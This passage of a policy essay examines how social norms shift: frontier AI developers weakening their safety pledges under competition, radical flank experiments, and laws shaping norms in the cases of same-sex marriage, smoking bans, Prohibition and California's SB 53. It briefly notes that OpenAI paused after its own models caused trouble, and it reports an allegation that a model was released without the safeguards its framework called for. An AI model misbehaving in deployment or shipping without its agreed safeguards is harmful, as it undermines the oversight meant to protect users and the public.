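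Competition explains which promises companies weakened. They kept publishing frameworks and testing models, which cost little compared with training a model. But they added conditions to the promises that could force them to wait while others went ahead.

The spread of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's, shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In the autumn of 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, whatever its competitors did. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement with METR and three other groups. OpenAI had Anthropic's example to follow, as in a race to the top, but government pressure and the damage to its reputation from the Hugging Face incident also gave it reasons to act. On 29 September both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,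 along with Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the accord calls for companies to have internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee.

President Trump called the accord morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising self-regulation. The accord creates no legal requirements, and none of the four layers Mascellino lists sets a capability level at which a company must stop.

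### When one company defects

Whether a norm survives a defector depends on what the defection costs everybody else. Suppose that a policy costs a company $c$ even if all its rivals keep it, and that each rival without the policy takes a further $d$ of its business. Let $r$ be what the company gains in approval from staff, customers and officials. If $m$ rivals have defected, it keeps the policy as long as

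$$r \geq c + dm$$

A company with $r = 10$, $c = 4$ and $d = 4$ can tolerate one defector but not two. If another company has an $r$ of only 7, it leaves after the first defection. That makes two defectors, so the others leave too. This is Granovetter's riot in reverse, and with only half a dozen leading AI developers, one company's character can decide the outcome. If $d$ is 1 instead of 4, the company with $r = 10$ can tolerate six defectors.

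For IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, $d$ was low in facial recognition, so it hardly mattered that Clearview never joined them. When Google made its weapons pledge, $r$ was high because thousands of its engineers cared. The pledge lasted until those engineers had less power and the market for military AI had grown. For frontier AI developers, $d$ may be enormous. A developer that stops for six months could lose its customers and its best researchers, and a company that believes its rivals are reckless will also think the world is worse off if they win.

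Amodei argues that $r$ can rise when rivals defect, because the last careful company becomes the obvious choice for people who care. That could hold for a while, but only if recruits and customers notice the difference and mean what they say. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear praise for it, which would give other companies a false impression of how much the practice matters. In Kuran's terms, that part of $r$ would rest on preference falsification. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic speeds up the race for more powerful AI in order to lead the race for safer AI, which isn't worthwhile if its safety standard is still inadequate.

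Serious developers are still expected to publish a safety framework, even though some companies ignored that norm or were late. Anthropic no longer promises unconditionally to stop when it can't make a model safe, and it weakened that promise before any rival had openly broken the norm. OpenAI's pause in 2026, after its own models had caused trouble, shows that a company can still stop alone for a time. Even so, OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. It has proposed common thresholds that would also bind its competitors, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a way to make the others agree.

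## Does demanding the extreme make the moderate look reasonable?

An extreme demand can make a milder one look more moderate, but in experiments this usually increases support for the milder demand only a little, and sometimes not at all. In the one pair of experiments that separated radical demands from radical tactics, only the tactics helped the moderates. Nobody has shown that the contrast changes which policies become law.

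According to the contrast version of the Overton window, campaigners should ask for more than they want. At least three mechanisms could make this work. Campaigners often call all of them anchoring, though the mechanisms lead to different predictions.

### Anchors, comparisons and concessions

Anchoring, strictly speaking, means that a number people have just heard pulls their own estimate towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) demonstrated this by spinning a rigged wheel of fortune and then asking people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

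In politics, an anchor would change how much of a policy people want. In Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias imagines a campaign for an American minimum wage of $50 an hour, at a time when the real minimum is $7.25 and the serious proposal is $15. Let $x$ be the wage that a voter would otherwise call fair, $A$ the anchor and $w$ the weight she gives it. Her new answer is

$$x' = (1-w)\,x + wA$$

If she would have said $12 and gives the $50 figure a weight of one tenth, she now says $15.80, so she wants more than the serious proposal offers.

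Comparison leaves her wishes alone and changes how the proposal looks. The psychologist Allen Parducci (1965) argued that people partly judge an item by where it falls between the lowest and highest they have in mind. If those are $L$ and $U$, an item at $p$ seems as extreme as

$$J = \frac{p - L}{U - L}$$

A $15 wage scores 0.61 on a range from $7.25 to $20, but only 0.18 if the top of the range is $50. The voter may still think $12 is fair, but $15 no longer seems ambitious to her. An essay from the Center for New Liberalism says that a $1.5 trillion programme would seem cheap beside a $40 trillion one, and calls this anchoring. By these definitions it is comparison, because the judgement of the smaller number moves away from the larger one.

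In bargaining, when one side makes a large request, is refused, and retreats to a smaller one, the side that refused feels some obligation to make a concession in return. In an experiment by Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975), students refused to spend two hours a week for two years counselling young offenders. Half of them then agreed to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, compared with 17 per cent of students who had heard only the zoo request. When a different person made the second request, the larger first request no longer increased agreement.

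That last result matters for politics because radicals and moderates are usually different people. If a radical group makes a demand and a moderate group makes a smaller one, neither has made a concession. The concession explanation fits better when a legislator introduces a sweeping bill and trims it to win votes. Yglesias says this happens all the time with bills to allow more housing, but only when the other legislators already accept the case for it, because they won't bargain with someone whose idea they think is stupid.

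### An extreme proposal on the menu

In six survey experiments, the political scientist Gabor Simonovits (2017) asked Americans to consider a moderate liberal policy and a moderate conservative one, and showed some participants a more extreme policy on one side as well. Adding the extreme policy made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it.

There was no sign that the extreme policy changed people's own positions on the issue. This is good evidence for comparison over anchoring or persuasion, both of which should have changed them. The gain in support follows from the change in how the moderate policy looks, because a centrist voter will feel closer to a moderately liberal policy that seems to have shifted towards the centre.

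These experiments come closest to testing the contrast version directly, and their results support it. But the extreme policies in a survey have no sponsor. In an election, someone has to propose them, and voters tend to punish that person. *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens' Preferences* describes experiments in which 2,006 Americans and 1,999 Israelis chose between hypothetical candidates. Taking extreme positions or speaking dogmatically reduced a candidate's support by an average of 16 percentage points. Participants penalised candidates from their own party as well as those from opposing parties.

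So contrast requires someone willing to become unpopular for another person's benefit. A think tank or a protest group can do this more easily than a politician can. Opponents can use contrast too. If someone answers the $50 campaign by proposing to abolish the minimum wage, the bottom of the range falls to zero and the $15 proposal's score rises from 0.18 to 0.30.

### Radical tactics and radical demands

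Most research on contrast concerns protest movements. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect" in 1984, studied the funding of American civil rights organisations in the 1960s. According to Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, he found that white donors gave more to moderate black organisations as more radical ones became active. It is hard to tell from such records whether the radical activity or the extra support came first, because radicals may turn to disruption when they see a moderate rival gaining support.

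*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments on Americans, one about animal rights (1,116 people) and one about the climate (1,656). Each participant read about two invented groups, the second of which was moderate. The description of the moderate group never changed, but the researchers varied what the first group wanted and, separately, how it behaved.

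In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and doused meat trucks in blood and entrails. In the climate experiment, it wanted to phase out fossil fuels either over 15 years or within one. It either marched peacefully, or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group came out as follows:

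| The other group's demand and tactics | Animal rights (scale of 1 to 7) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates only slightly, by about 0.14 of a standard deviation in each experiment. If you picked at random one person who had read about the radical tactics and one who hadn't, the first would be more supportive about 54 per cent of the time. Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

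This fits poorly with the contrast version, which is a theory about demands. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders judge a group more by its actions than by its mission statement. The results may differ from Simonovits's for a simpler reason. His participants compared policies of the same kind, whereas the moderate climate group mainly wanted to educate the public and help communities prepare. It set no date for ending fossil fuels, so participants had no later date that might seem modest beside a one-year deadline.

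The radicals also lost far more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, asking for an end to eating animals lowered the radical group's support from 4.46 to 2.53 and had no measurable effect on support for the moderates. Radical tactics lowered the radical group's support by about one point and raised the moderates' by a quarter of a point.

Simpson and colleagues argue that the moderate group gained support because it seemed less radical next to the radicals, so people identified with it more. They point out that anchoring would have had the opposite effect, pulling people's ratings of the second group towards their ratings of the first.

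### Looking for the effect again

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, found a larger gain in Britain and no clear gain in the United States. Their 485 British participants read an invented news story about two student groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. The main group was peaceful in both versions compared here. The smaller group was peaceful in one version, and in the other it harassed people and injured a security guard. Support for the main group was half a standard deviation higher when the smaller group was violent.

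The 455 American participants read about a campaign against fracking, in which the violent group rioted and vandalised the mayor's house. Support for the peaceful group rose by 0.16 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Support for the violent group was 0.54 standard deviations lower than in a version of the story in which both groups were violent. The peaceful group gained support among people who already sympathised with environmental causes, but the difference between sympathisers and everyone else was not statistically significant.

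Simpson and colleagues thought people supported the peaceful group more because the violent one made it look less extreme, but neither study found that change in perception. The British participants rated the peaceful group as slightly more extreme when it appeared beside a violent one, and the Americans rated it about the same. Perhaps people moved towards the peaceful group to distance themselves from the violent one, without changing their minds about how radical the peaceful group was.

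Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (0.03 of a standard deviation). This result is evidence against a gain of half a standard deviation among Americans, but only weak evidence about a small one. A study needs about 1,600 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 of a standard deviation.

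Larger European experiments give more reason for doubt. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a survey of 8,001 French people, nearly five times as many as in Simpson's climate experiment. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and it did not increase support for a more moderate group.

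In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) asked 1,698 people in Germany to read about a climate protest in Berlin. When the protesters blocked a street instead of gathering in the park beside it, approval of their actions fell from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale. Support for their demands stayed the same, and so did feelings towards Fridays for Future, the moderate school-strike movement. The sample leaned left and was two-thirds male, but the pattern was much the same among the groups it under-represented.

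### A week on the M25

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for most of a working week by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew of the plan and commissioned a survey of the British public just before the protests. It surveyed 1,415 of the same people again within a week or so after the protests ended.

Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The more aware people became of Just Stop Oil, the more their support for Friends of the Earth tended to rise. Social Change Lab concluded that Just Stop Oil's radicalism had helped Friends of the Earth.

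Just Stop Oil probably didn't cause the whole rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil grew by 0.21 on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 more support. If those figures use the same scale, growing awareness accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06 rise in average support, or roughly a third.

Even that third may not be an effect of the protests. The United Nations climate conference COP27 opened the day before they began, so people who followed the news that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change in general. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil should then also have been linked to greater support for climate policies, and it wasn't. This is a fair answer, but other differences between people who noticed the protests and people who ignored them could still explain the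 result. Social Change Lab acknowledges that its survey asked about the two groups back to back, which may have sharpened the contrast between them.

*Nature Sustainability* published a version of the study in 2024. Its title describes radical protests only as "linked to" greater support for moderate organisations. Sam Nadel of Social Change Lab went further in Big Issue, writing that awareness of a protest "made people more likely" to support Friends of the Earth. The survey can't establish causation, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to hear about the motorway protest.

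The results for climate policy are less encouraging to campaigners than those for Friends of the Earth. Growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, though this could be due to chance. There were also signs of polarisation. Awareness was associated with lower support among people who felt distant from Friends of the Earth and higher support among those who felt close to it.

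### Why the results differ

A review by Chamberlain and Madsen (2025), summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found that radicals can help or hurt moderates, and that harm seems more likely when the radicals are violent. But violence can't explain the differences between these experiments. In the British experiment where moderates gained the most, the radicals injured a guard, while the German protesters who didn't help Fridays for Future only sat in a road.

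Differences in what participants were shown seem to explain the results better. The moderates gained in studies that presented the two groups together, either in one article or one after the other. Joly's participants read about a single protest and then rated organisations they had known for years. A short news story is unlikely to change how Germans see Fridays for Future after months of coverage of people glued to roads. The French result is harder to explain this way, and because that study is the largest, I give it more weight than any other single experiment here.

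Simpson and colleagues note that their experiments did not include an opponent. In a real campaign, the other side tries to convince the public that the moderates and the radicals are the same people. If it succeeds, the moderates share the blame. The moderates can denounce the radicals, which should sharpen the contrast but may start a fight within the movement.

Researchers also disagree about whether extreme tactics harm the cause itself. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff in which extreme protests made people identify less with causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which people turned against the activists but did not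 become less supportive of climate action. In Simpson's experiments, radical tactics also did not change people's support for climate policies or their willingness to eat less meat. So a moderate group may become more popular without gaining support for its policies.

### "Abolish the police" and single-payer health care

Yglesias objects that the contrast version gives activists an excuse for bad ideas. Someone who can't defend a proposal can say it was only meant to shift the window, and allies who think it is foolish have a reason to keep quiet. As a test, he suggests asking whether the other side's extremists have ever made its moderates more appealing to you. To Yglesias, Donald Trump's flirtations with racists made the whole administration look driven by cruelty, rather than making his immigration policies seem mild.

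He adds that American support for immigration reached a record high under Trump. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If public opinion tends to move against the direction of government policy, support would have risen under any president who restricted immigration, whatever his rhetoric.

Yglesias's main example is "abolish the police", a slogan that spread after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. The critic Emily VanDerWerff defended it at the time as more about discourse than policy, arguing that merely stating the phrase "shifts the Overton window". Yglesias replies that the slogan made Democratic leaders want to avoid the subject of police reform. The effort to remake policing in Minneapolis collapsed, and in November 2021 its voters rejected a proposal to replace the police department. The House of Representatives had passed a policing bill named after Floyd in March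 2021, but Senate negotiations failed that September. The case is at best suggestive evidence for Yglesias's view, because Republican opposition could have sunk the bill even without the slogan.

Yglesias's contrasting example is single-payer health care, in which the government insures everyone. Bernie Sanders campaigned for it in 2016. Yglesias says the health plan Joe Biden ran on in 2020 seemed fairly moderate by then, but would have seemed aggressively liberal if Barack Obama had backed it in 2012. Yglesias accepts that this was a real framing effect. He thinks it was constructive because single-payer is a reasonable idea, already used in Canada and, for the elderly, in the United States.

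This concession is also the best reply to Yglesias. Sincere radicals who argued well did widen the debate before their ideas could win an election. Yglesias himself praises the writer Andrew Sullivan for making the case for same-sex marriage when hardly any politician would support it. On this view, the trouble with "abolish the police" was that too few people found it convincing, and campaigners shouldn't conclude from it that they must ask only for what is already popular.

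The reply is persuasive, but it supports Overton's original theory at least as much as the contrast version. Sanders convinced some people that single-payer was a good idea, and he also made Biden's plan look modest. Nobody can say how much each effect contributed. The evidence also doesn't show that comparison works because of sincerity, since the extreme policies in Simonovits's surveys had no advocates. Sincerity and good arguments probably matter more in bargaining, where the other side has to believe a demand is serious before a retreat from it counts as a concession.

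### When to expect it to work

Contrast with an extreme demand should help a moderate proposal most when the moderate one is already close to acceptable and the two differ on a scale that people can see, such as a wage or a deadline. If a voter would never accept a $15 minimum wage, someone else's demand for $50 gives them no reason to change their mind. People also need to see the two proposals together and think of them as coming from different camps.

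An extreme demand should do little to make a moderate one look reasonable when the public already has a firm impression of both groups, as in Germany, or when the extreme demand is so obscure that only activists hear of it. It also can't do much for a moderate proposal that voters support but hardly care about, because making the proposal look less radical doesn't make voters care more about the issue.

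Radicals are most likely to cause a backlash against moderates when voters blame the moderates for what the radicals do. Dasch and colleagues cite a study that found the Green Party received fewer votes in places near environmental sabotage, although the party may not have been involved. Political parties are especially vulnerable because their moderates and radicals appear on the ballot under the same party name.

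### Police budgets after 2020

Several studies have examined policy after the 2020 protests, when many Black Lives Matter activists demanded that cities "defund" the police. *Defended or defunded?* compared the 300 largest American cities and found that protest had no overall effect on police budgets but led states to adopt police reforms. *"Defund" or "Refund" the Police?* found no strong evidence of defunding in about 100 large cities. Ferrer and Nguy, in *Did last year's Black Lives Matter protests push cities to defund police?*, found modest, inconsistent changes and noted that fewer than one in five Americans supported defunding. Levine, in *BLM protests and backlash*, describes an analysis of budgets in 264 cities by Mathis Ebbinghaus, Nathan Bailey and Jacob Rubel (2024). According to the analysis's title, the slogan "sparked political backlash".

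Activists demanded that the police be defunded, and state legislatures passed milder reforms. The demand could have helped by making those reforms look moderate. But legislatures would also have passed them if the protests had persuaded people that policing needed reform and the demand to defund it had contributed nothing, or had even made reform harder. These studies measure the effect of protest as a whole and can't separate the effect of the demand from that of the marches, the video of Floyd's death or the news coverage.

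Biden's health plan also leaves open whether contrast changes laws. It is probably the clearest American example of a proposal that came to look moderate beside a more radical one, but Congress never enacted its central idea, a public insurance plan open to everyone. To find out, researchers would need to compare the laws passed in places that had similar protests but different demands.

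## Do laws follow norms, or do norms follow laws?

Norms usually begin to change before the law does, but a new law can spread the change by changing what people believe about one another. It is less clear that laws change private opinions. In Lehman's sequence, society changes first and policy last, so a campaign ends with a law. If laws also change norms, a law can come partway through a campaign, and campaigners might do better to win a weak law early than to wait until the public is ready for a strong one.

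### What a law can do besides punish

A law can influence attitudes and behaviour apart from its penalties, which legal scholars call its expressive effect. Part of this effect arises because elected legislators want to keep their seats, so people can treat a new law as evidence of what most voters accept. *Expressive law and social norms* (Nadler, 2024) gives the example of white Southerners in the mid-twentieth century who had come to doubt racial segregation but kept quiet because they thought public support for it was very strong. A law can correct this kind of misperception, known as pluralistic ignorance, if people believe the law reflects public opinion. It can also mislead them, since legislators often misjudge their own voters.

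A law can also make a practice rare or awkward. An office worker who has to go outside to smoke may smoke less, and her colleagues will see less of it. People tend to adjust their attitudes to match what they already do, but Nadler notes that this depends on their feeling that they chose to do it. A heavy-handed law may therefore make people obey without changing their attitudes.

Finally, a law can change who has to justify themselves. After a smoking ban, a smoker in a restaurant needs an excuse, rather than the diner who objects to the smoke. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, the legal scholar Richard McAdams suggests that a ban can make non-smokers readier to confront smokers, and that smokers who expect this may give way. Depoorter and Tontrup's *Aspirational Laws in Action* describes a field experiment in Germany, run when the authorities hardly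 enforced a new public smoking ban. The ban made people more sensitive to smoking that violated their rights, whatever they thought of the law. Depoorter and Tontrup consider this partly a drawback, because a right that nobody enforces can create friction between people.

Most evidence of laws' expressive effects on norms is hard to interpret because laws and norms change together. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021) avoided this problem in *Law and Norms* by studying laws that set an arbitrary numerical threshold, such as a blood alcohol limit of 0.08 per cent. Driving at 0.081 is practically as dangerous as driving at 0.079, so if people think it is much less acceptable, the law is probably the reason.

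In their model, someone who has an opportunity $o$ to gain at other people's expense gets

$$u = \left(t - pK\,\mathbf{1}[o>\bar{o}] - \theta\,x(o)\right)a + E(\theta \mid \Omega)$$

where $a$ is 1 if the person takes the opportunity and 0 otherwise, $t$ is the gain, $x(o)$ is the harm to others, and $\theta$ is how much the person minds causing harm. If the opportunity lies beyond the legal limit $\bar{o}$, the person also faces a penalty $K$ with probability $p$. The last term is reputation, meaning what other people infer about $\theta$ from what they observe, $\Omega$. Someone who goes past the limit despite the penalty seems to care less about others than someone who stops just short of it. Disapproval can therefore jump at the limit even though the harm barely changes.

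The researchers described such cases to 1,248 people in Britain and paid them for matching other people's answers, so that they would report the norm and not their private opinion. Disapproval jumped at the legal limit for sex with minors, selling alcohol to minors and carrying undeclared cash across a border. For drink-driving and speeding, the jump was small or absent. Invented limits with no legal force produced no jump. The published version, *Law and Norms* (2023), covers 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. This is good evidence that laws can affect norms about where to draw the line on conduct people mostly disapprove of already, but it doesn't show that a law can make a respectable practice shameful.

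### Same-sex marriage before and after the ruling

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples could marry anywhere in the country. Most Americans already supported same-sex marriage. The polling figures below come from Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.* and *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026).

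| Year | Americans in favour | What happened in law |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | Congress barred federal recognition of same-sex marriages |
| 2004 | 42% | Massachusetts became the first state to allow them |
| 2011 | First majority | New York allowed them |
| 2016 | 61% | The Supreme Court had legalised them nationwide a year earlier |
| 2022 | 71% | Congress wrote recognition into federal law |
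| 2026 | 65% | The ruling still stood |

Support grew by about 1.9 percentage points a year from 1996 to 2004, 1.6 from 2004 to 2016, and 1.7 from 2016 to 2022. If the first state law or the ruling had changed many minds, growth should have sped up afterwards, unless it would otherwise have slowed. Lehman's order of events therefore looks right for national opinion.

In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015. Immediately after the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage, participants perceived more public support for it than before, but their own opinions did not change. *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, an article by Paluck's research group in Behavioral Scientist, adds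 that liberals and conservatives showed the same pattern.

Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck had run an experiment with more than 1,600 people, described in ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some read that the Court would probably rule in favour, and others that it probably wouldn't. Those who expected a favourable ruling estimated higher public support and expressed more favourable opinions of their own. The results of the experiment and the survey therefore differ on personal attitudes. I would trust the survey more on this point, because it followed people through the real event, whereas participants in the experiment answered soon after reading a single article.

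A later ruling suggests that people learn less from a court's decision than from how others react to it. In May 2022, someone leaked a draft of the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Paluck's group was tracking about 3,000 people, whose estimates of how many Americans supported legal abortion rose after the leak, the opposite of what the Court's decision might have suggested. Their personal opinions again stayed the same. Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, attribute the shift to extensive coverage of opposition to the ruling. In 2015, by contrast, the news had been full of weddings and rainbow flags. So a law may have little effect on a norm if nobody notices it, and may weaken the norm its supporters want if the most visible reaction is anger.

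### What happened in the states

Changes too slow for a five-month survey to detect might still show up over several years. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues looked for them in *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (2019). They used about a million responses collected over 12 years by Project Implicit, a website that asks visitors how they feel about various groups and tests for biases they may not report. States legalised same-sex marriage at different times, so the researchers could compare the trend in each state before and after. Anti-gay bias had been steady or falling before legalisation, and fell about twice as fast afterwards.

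The exception was 15 states that legalised same-sex marriage only when the Supreme Court made them, where anti-gay bias rose after the ruling. Eric Hehman, the senior researcher, suggests in McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* that support in those states had not yet reached a tipping point. The researchers also checked surveys of more than 10,000 voters from 2008, 2012 and 2016. Pacific Standard's *Legalizing Gay Marriage Reduced Homophobia* describes the overall effect of state laws as positive "if not huge".

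States did not legalise at random, however. Campaigners were likely to win in states where attitudes were about to improve quickly, and Hehman accepts that the effect may run in both directions. People who visit a website about bias are not typical of their state, and the mix of visitors may change from year to year. The distinction between states that chose same-sex marriage and states that had it imposed is also less clear than it sounds, because state judges legalised it in Massachusetts and Iowa without a vote by the legislature.

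Other researchers, including Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016), looked for a backlash in survey experiments and found none, even among evangelical Christians. *Backlash or a Positive Response?* compared surveys of Nebraskans before and after the ruling and found significantly higher support for same-sex marriage afterwards. Nebraska banned same-sex marriage until the ruling, so by Ofosu's account its residents should have become more hostile. The studies measured different attitudes, and someone can accept a marriage law and still feel cold towards gay people. The backlash may also have been brief, as Hehman told Inverse that it had probably evened out within a few years.

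The larger reversal came later, among Republicans. Gallup found that their support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent in 2026, while Democrats' support hardly changed. Fortune (2026) reports a rising push in some states to ban same-sex marriage again. Same-sex marriage stayed legal nationwide throughout this period, so legality alone did not sustain the norm among Republicans. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders attacked diversity programmes, which fits the evidence that voters often take their views from their party.

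### Smoking indoors

Smoking is a better case of law and norm strengthening each other, because the laws came in many steps and researchers can compare opinion and behaviour along the way. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, the year after the Surgeon General's report on smoking and disease. In 1975 Minnesota required many public places to set aside no-smoking areas. In a 1987 national poll, only 17 per cent of Americans wanted a complete ban on smoking in restaurants. California banned smoking in most indoor workplaces, including restaurants, in 1995 and in bars in 1998. By 2005, 54 per cent of Americans favoured a complete restaurant ban. The share of adults who smoked had fallen to 21 per cent by then, and to about 11 per cent by 2023.

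California's ban came before a national majority supported the idea, but it followed two decades of milder rules and growing evidence that second-hand smoke causes disease. Nadler describes the science, public concern and regulation as each reinforcing the other two. These dates don't show how much each contributed, and taxes and lawsuits also contributed.

Ireland banned smoking in pubs, restaurants and other workplaces all at once, in March 2004, which makes the ban's effect easier to see. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2006) surveyed smokers there before and after. The share who saw people smoking on their last visit to a pub fell from 98 per cent to 5 per cent, while smoking in pubs stayed common in the United Kingdom, which had no such law yet. Irish smokers' support for a complete ban rose from 13 to 46 per cent for pubs and from 45 to 77 per cent for restaurants. Smokers had the most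 to lose from the law, but many came to support it within about a year. Most Irish adults didn't smoke, however, so the government could rely on the majority's support from the start.

### The Mackinac Center's drunk-driving story

The Mackinac Center uses drunk driving to explain how the window shifts. In its version, society was lenient until Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a driver killed her daughter. Decades of advocacy followed, and today every state has tough penalties that no politician would dare to weaken. The centre gives no figures for opinion or behaviour. It also says Lightner lobbied for a higher drinking age and lower alcohol limits, so she was trying to persuade legislators and the public at the same time.

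Laws also changed midway through this history. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, and all of them had complied by 1988. In 2000 it used the same threat to get states to adopt a blood alcohol limit of 0.08 per cent, which the last state did in 2004. Polls showed that most Americans wanted the higher drinking age, but legislatures that raised it to keep highway money were not simply following voters.

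National roadside surveys found that the share of drivers on weekend nights with a blood alcohol level over 0.08 per cent fell from 7.5 per cent in 1973 to 5.4 per cent in 1986 and 2.2 per cent in 2007. Harold Grasmick and colleagues (1993) compared surveys of adults in Oklahoma City from 1982 and 1990. In 1990, fewer people were inclined to drive drunk, and more said they would feel ashamed if they did. The researchers thought that shame had contributed more to this change than fear of punishment.

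The centre is right that opinion shifted and that weakening these laws would now be unpopular, but its story doesn't show that the shift came before the laws. The experiments by Lane and colleagues suggest that the exact legal limit has little to do with the shame, which probably comes more from the campaign, the arrests and the publicity for victims.

### Prohibition and the duel

A law can also be so far ahead of norms that people ignore it. From January 1920 the Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks throughout the United States. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel (1991) estimated Americans' drinking from measures such as arrests for drunkenness and deaths from liver disease. They estimated that it fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose to between 60 and 70 per cent of that level over the next several years. The country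 repealed the amendment in December 1933.

Prohibition had wide support among politicians, since the amendment needed approval from two thirds of Congress and three quarters of the states. But a law also needs support from the people it regulates. Congress made that support harder to get by banning drinks with more than 0.5 per cent alcohol, including beer and light wine. Some people who had wanted to close the saloons had not expected the ban to cover beer.

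In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2014), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson explain why such laws collapse. The authorities can check only a few people, so they rely on others to report violations. Law-breakers have a reason not to report anyone, because an investigation might catch them too. If 10 per cent of people break a law and everyone deals with partners at random, a law-breaker has a 90 per cent chance of dealing with someone who might report the violation. If a stricter law suddenly makes 60 per cent of people law-breakers, that chance falls to 40 per cent, and breaking the law becomes safer for everybody. Acemoglu and Jackson conclude that gradual tightening can change a norm where an abrupt ban would backfire.

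Their historical example, from VoxEU, is duelling. Louis XIII outlawed it in France in 1626, and he and his successor, Louis XIV, executed officers for it. Yet French officers are thought to have fought more than 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, with over 4,000 deaths. Witnesses belonged to the same class as the duellists and shared their code of honour, so they rarely informed on them.

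During Prohibition in the United States, drinkers and bartenders had little reason to complain about illegal drinking, just as duellists' friends had little reason to complain about duels. But a smoker in a restaurant sits among people who dislike the smoke and so have a reason to complain. That difference may explain why Ireland could ban smoking in pubs in one step even though Prohibition failed.

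### Does a modest AI law lead to a stricter one?

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is deliberately modest. It applies to developers of the most advanced AI models, with the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Most leading companies had already published such frameworks voluntarily, and each still decides what its framework requires. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, so the law will have to rely mainly on something other than fines.

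The argument that SB 53 builds a norm for stricter rules uses smoking laws as a precedent. Minnesota began with no-smoking areas in 1975 and banned smoking in restaurants and bars in 2007. By Acemoglu and Jackson's reasoning, a law that most companies already obey is a good start, because a company that breaks it will stand out and its employees will have less reason to stay silent. SB 53 also changes who has to explain themselves. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI denied this and defended its reading of the framework. A year earlier, this would have been a complaint about a broken promise, but under SB 53 it was an allegation that OpenAI had broken the law.

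The opposing argument is that a modest law satisfies the demand for a strong one. This could happen with AI if the public behaves like a thermostat, wanting less further regulation once some has passed. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies. All three groups became less interested in strict regulation, and the effect was largest when every company in the industry had joined. A law that requires every large developer to have a framework could have the same effect. The tobacco industry seems to have understood this, because it promoted separate smoking areas as an alternative to bans and backed state laws that stopped cities from going further.

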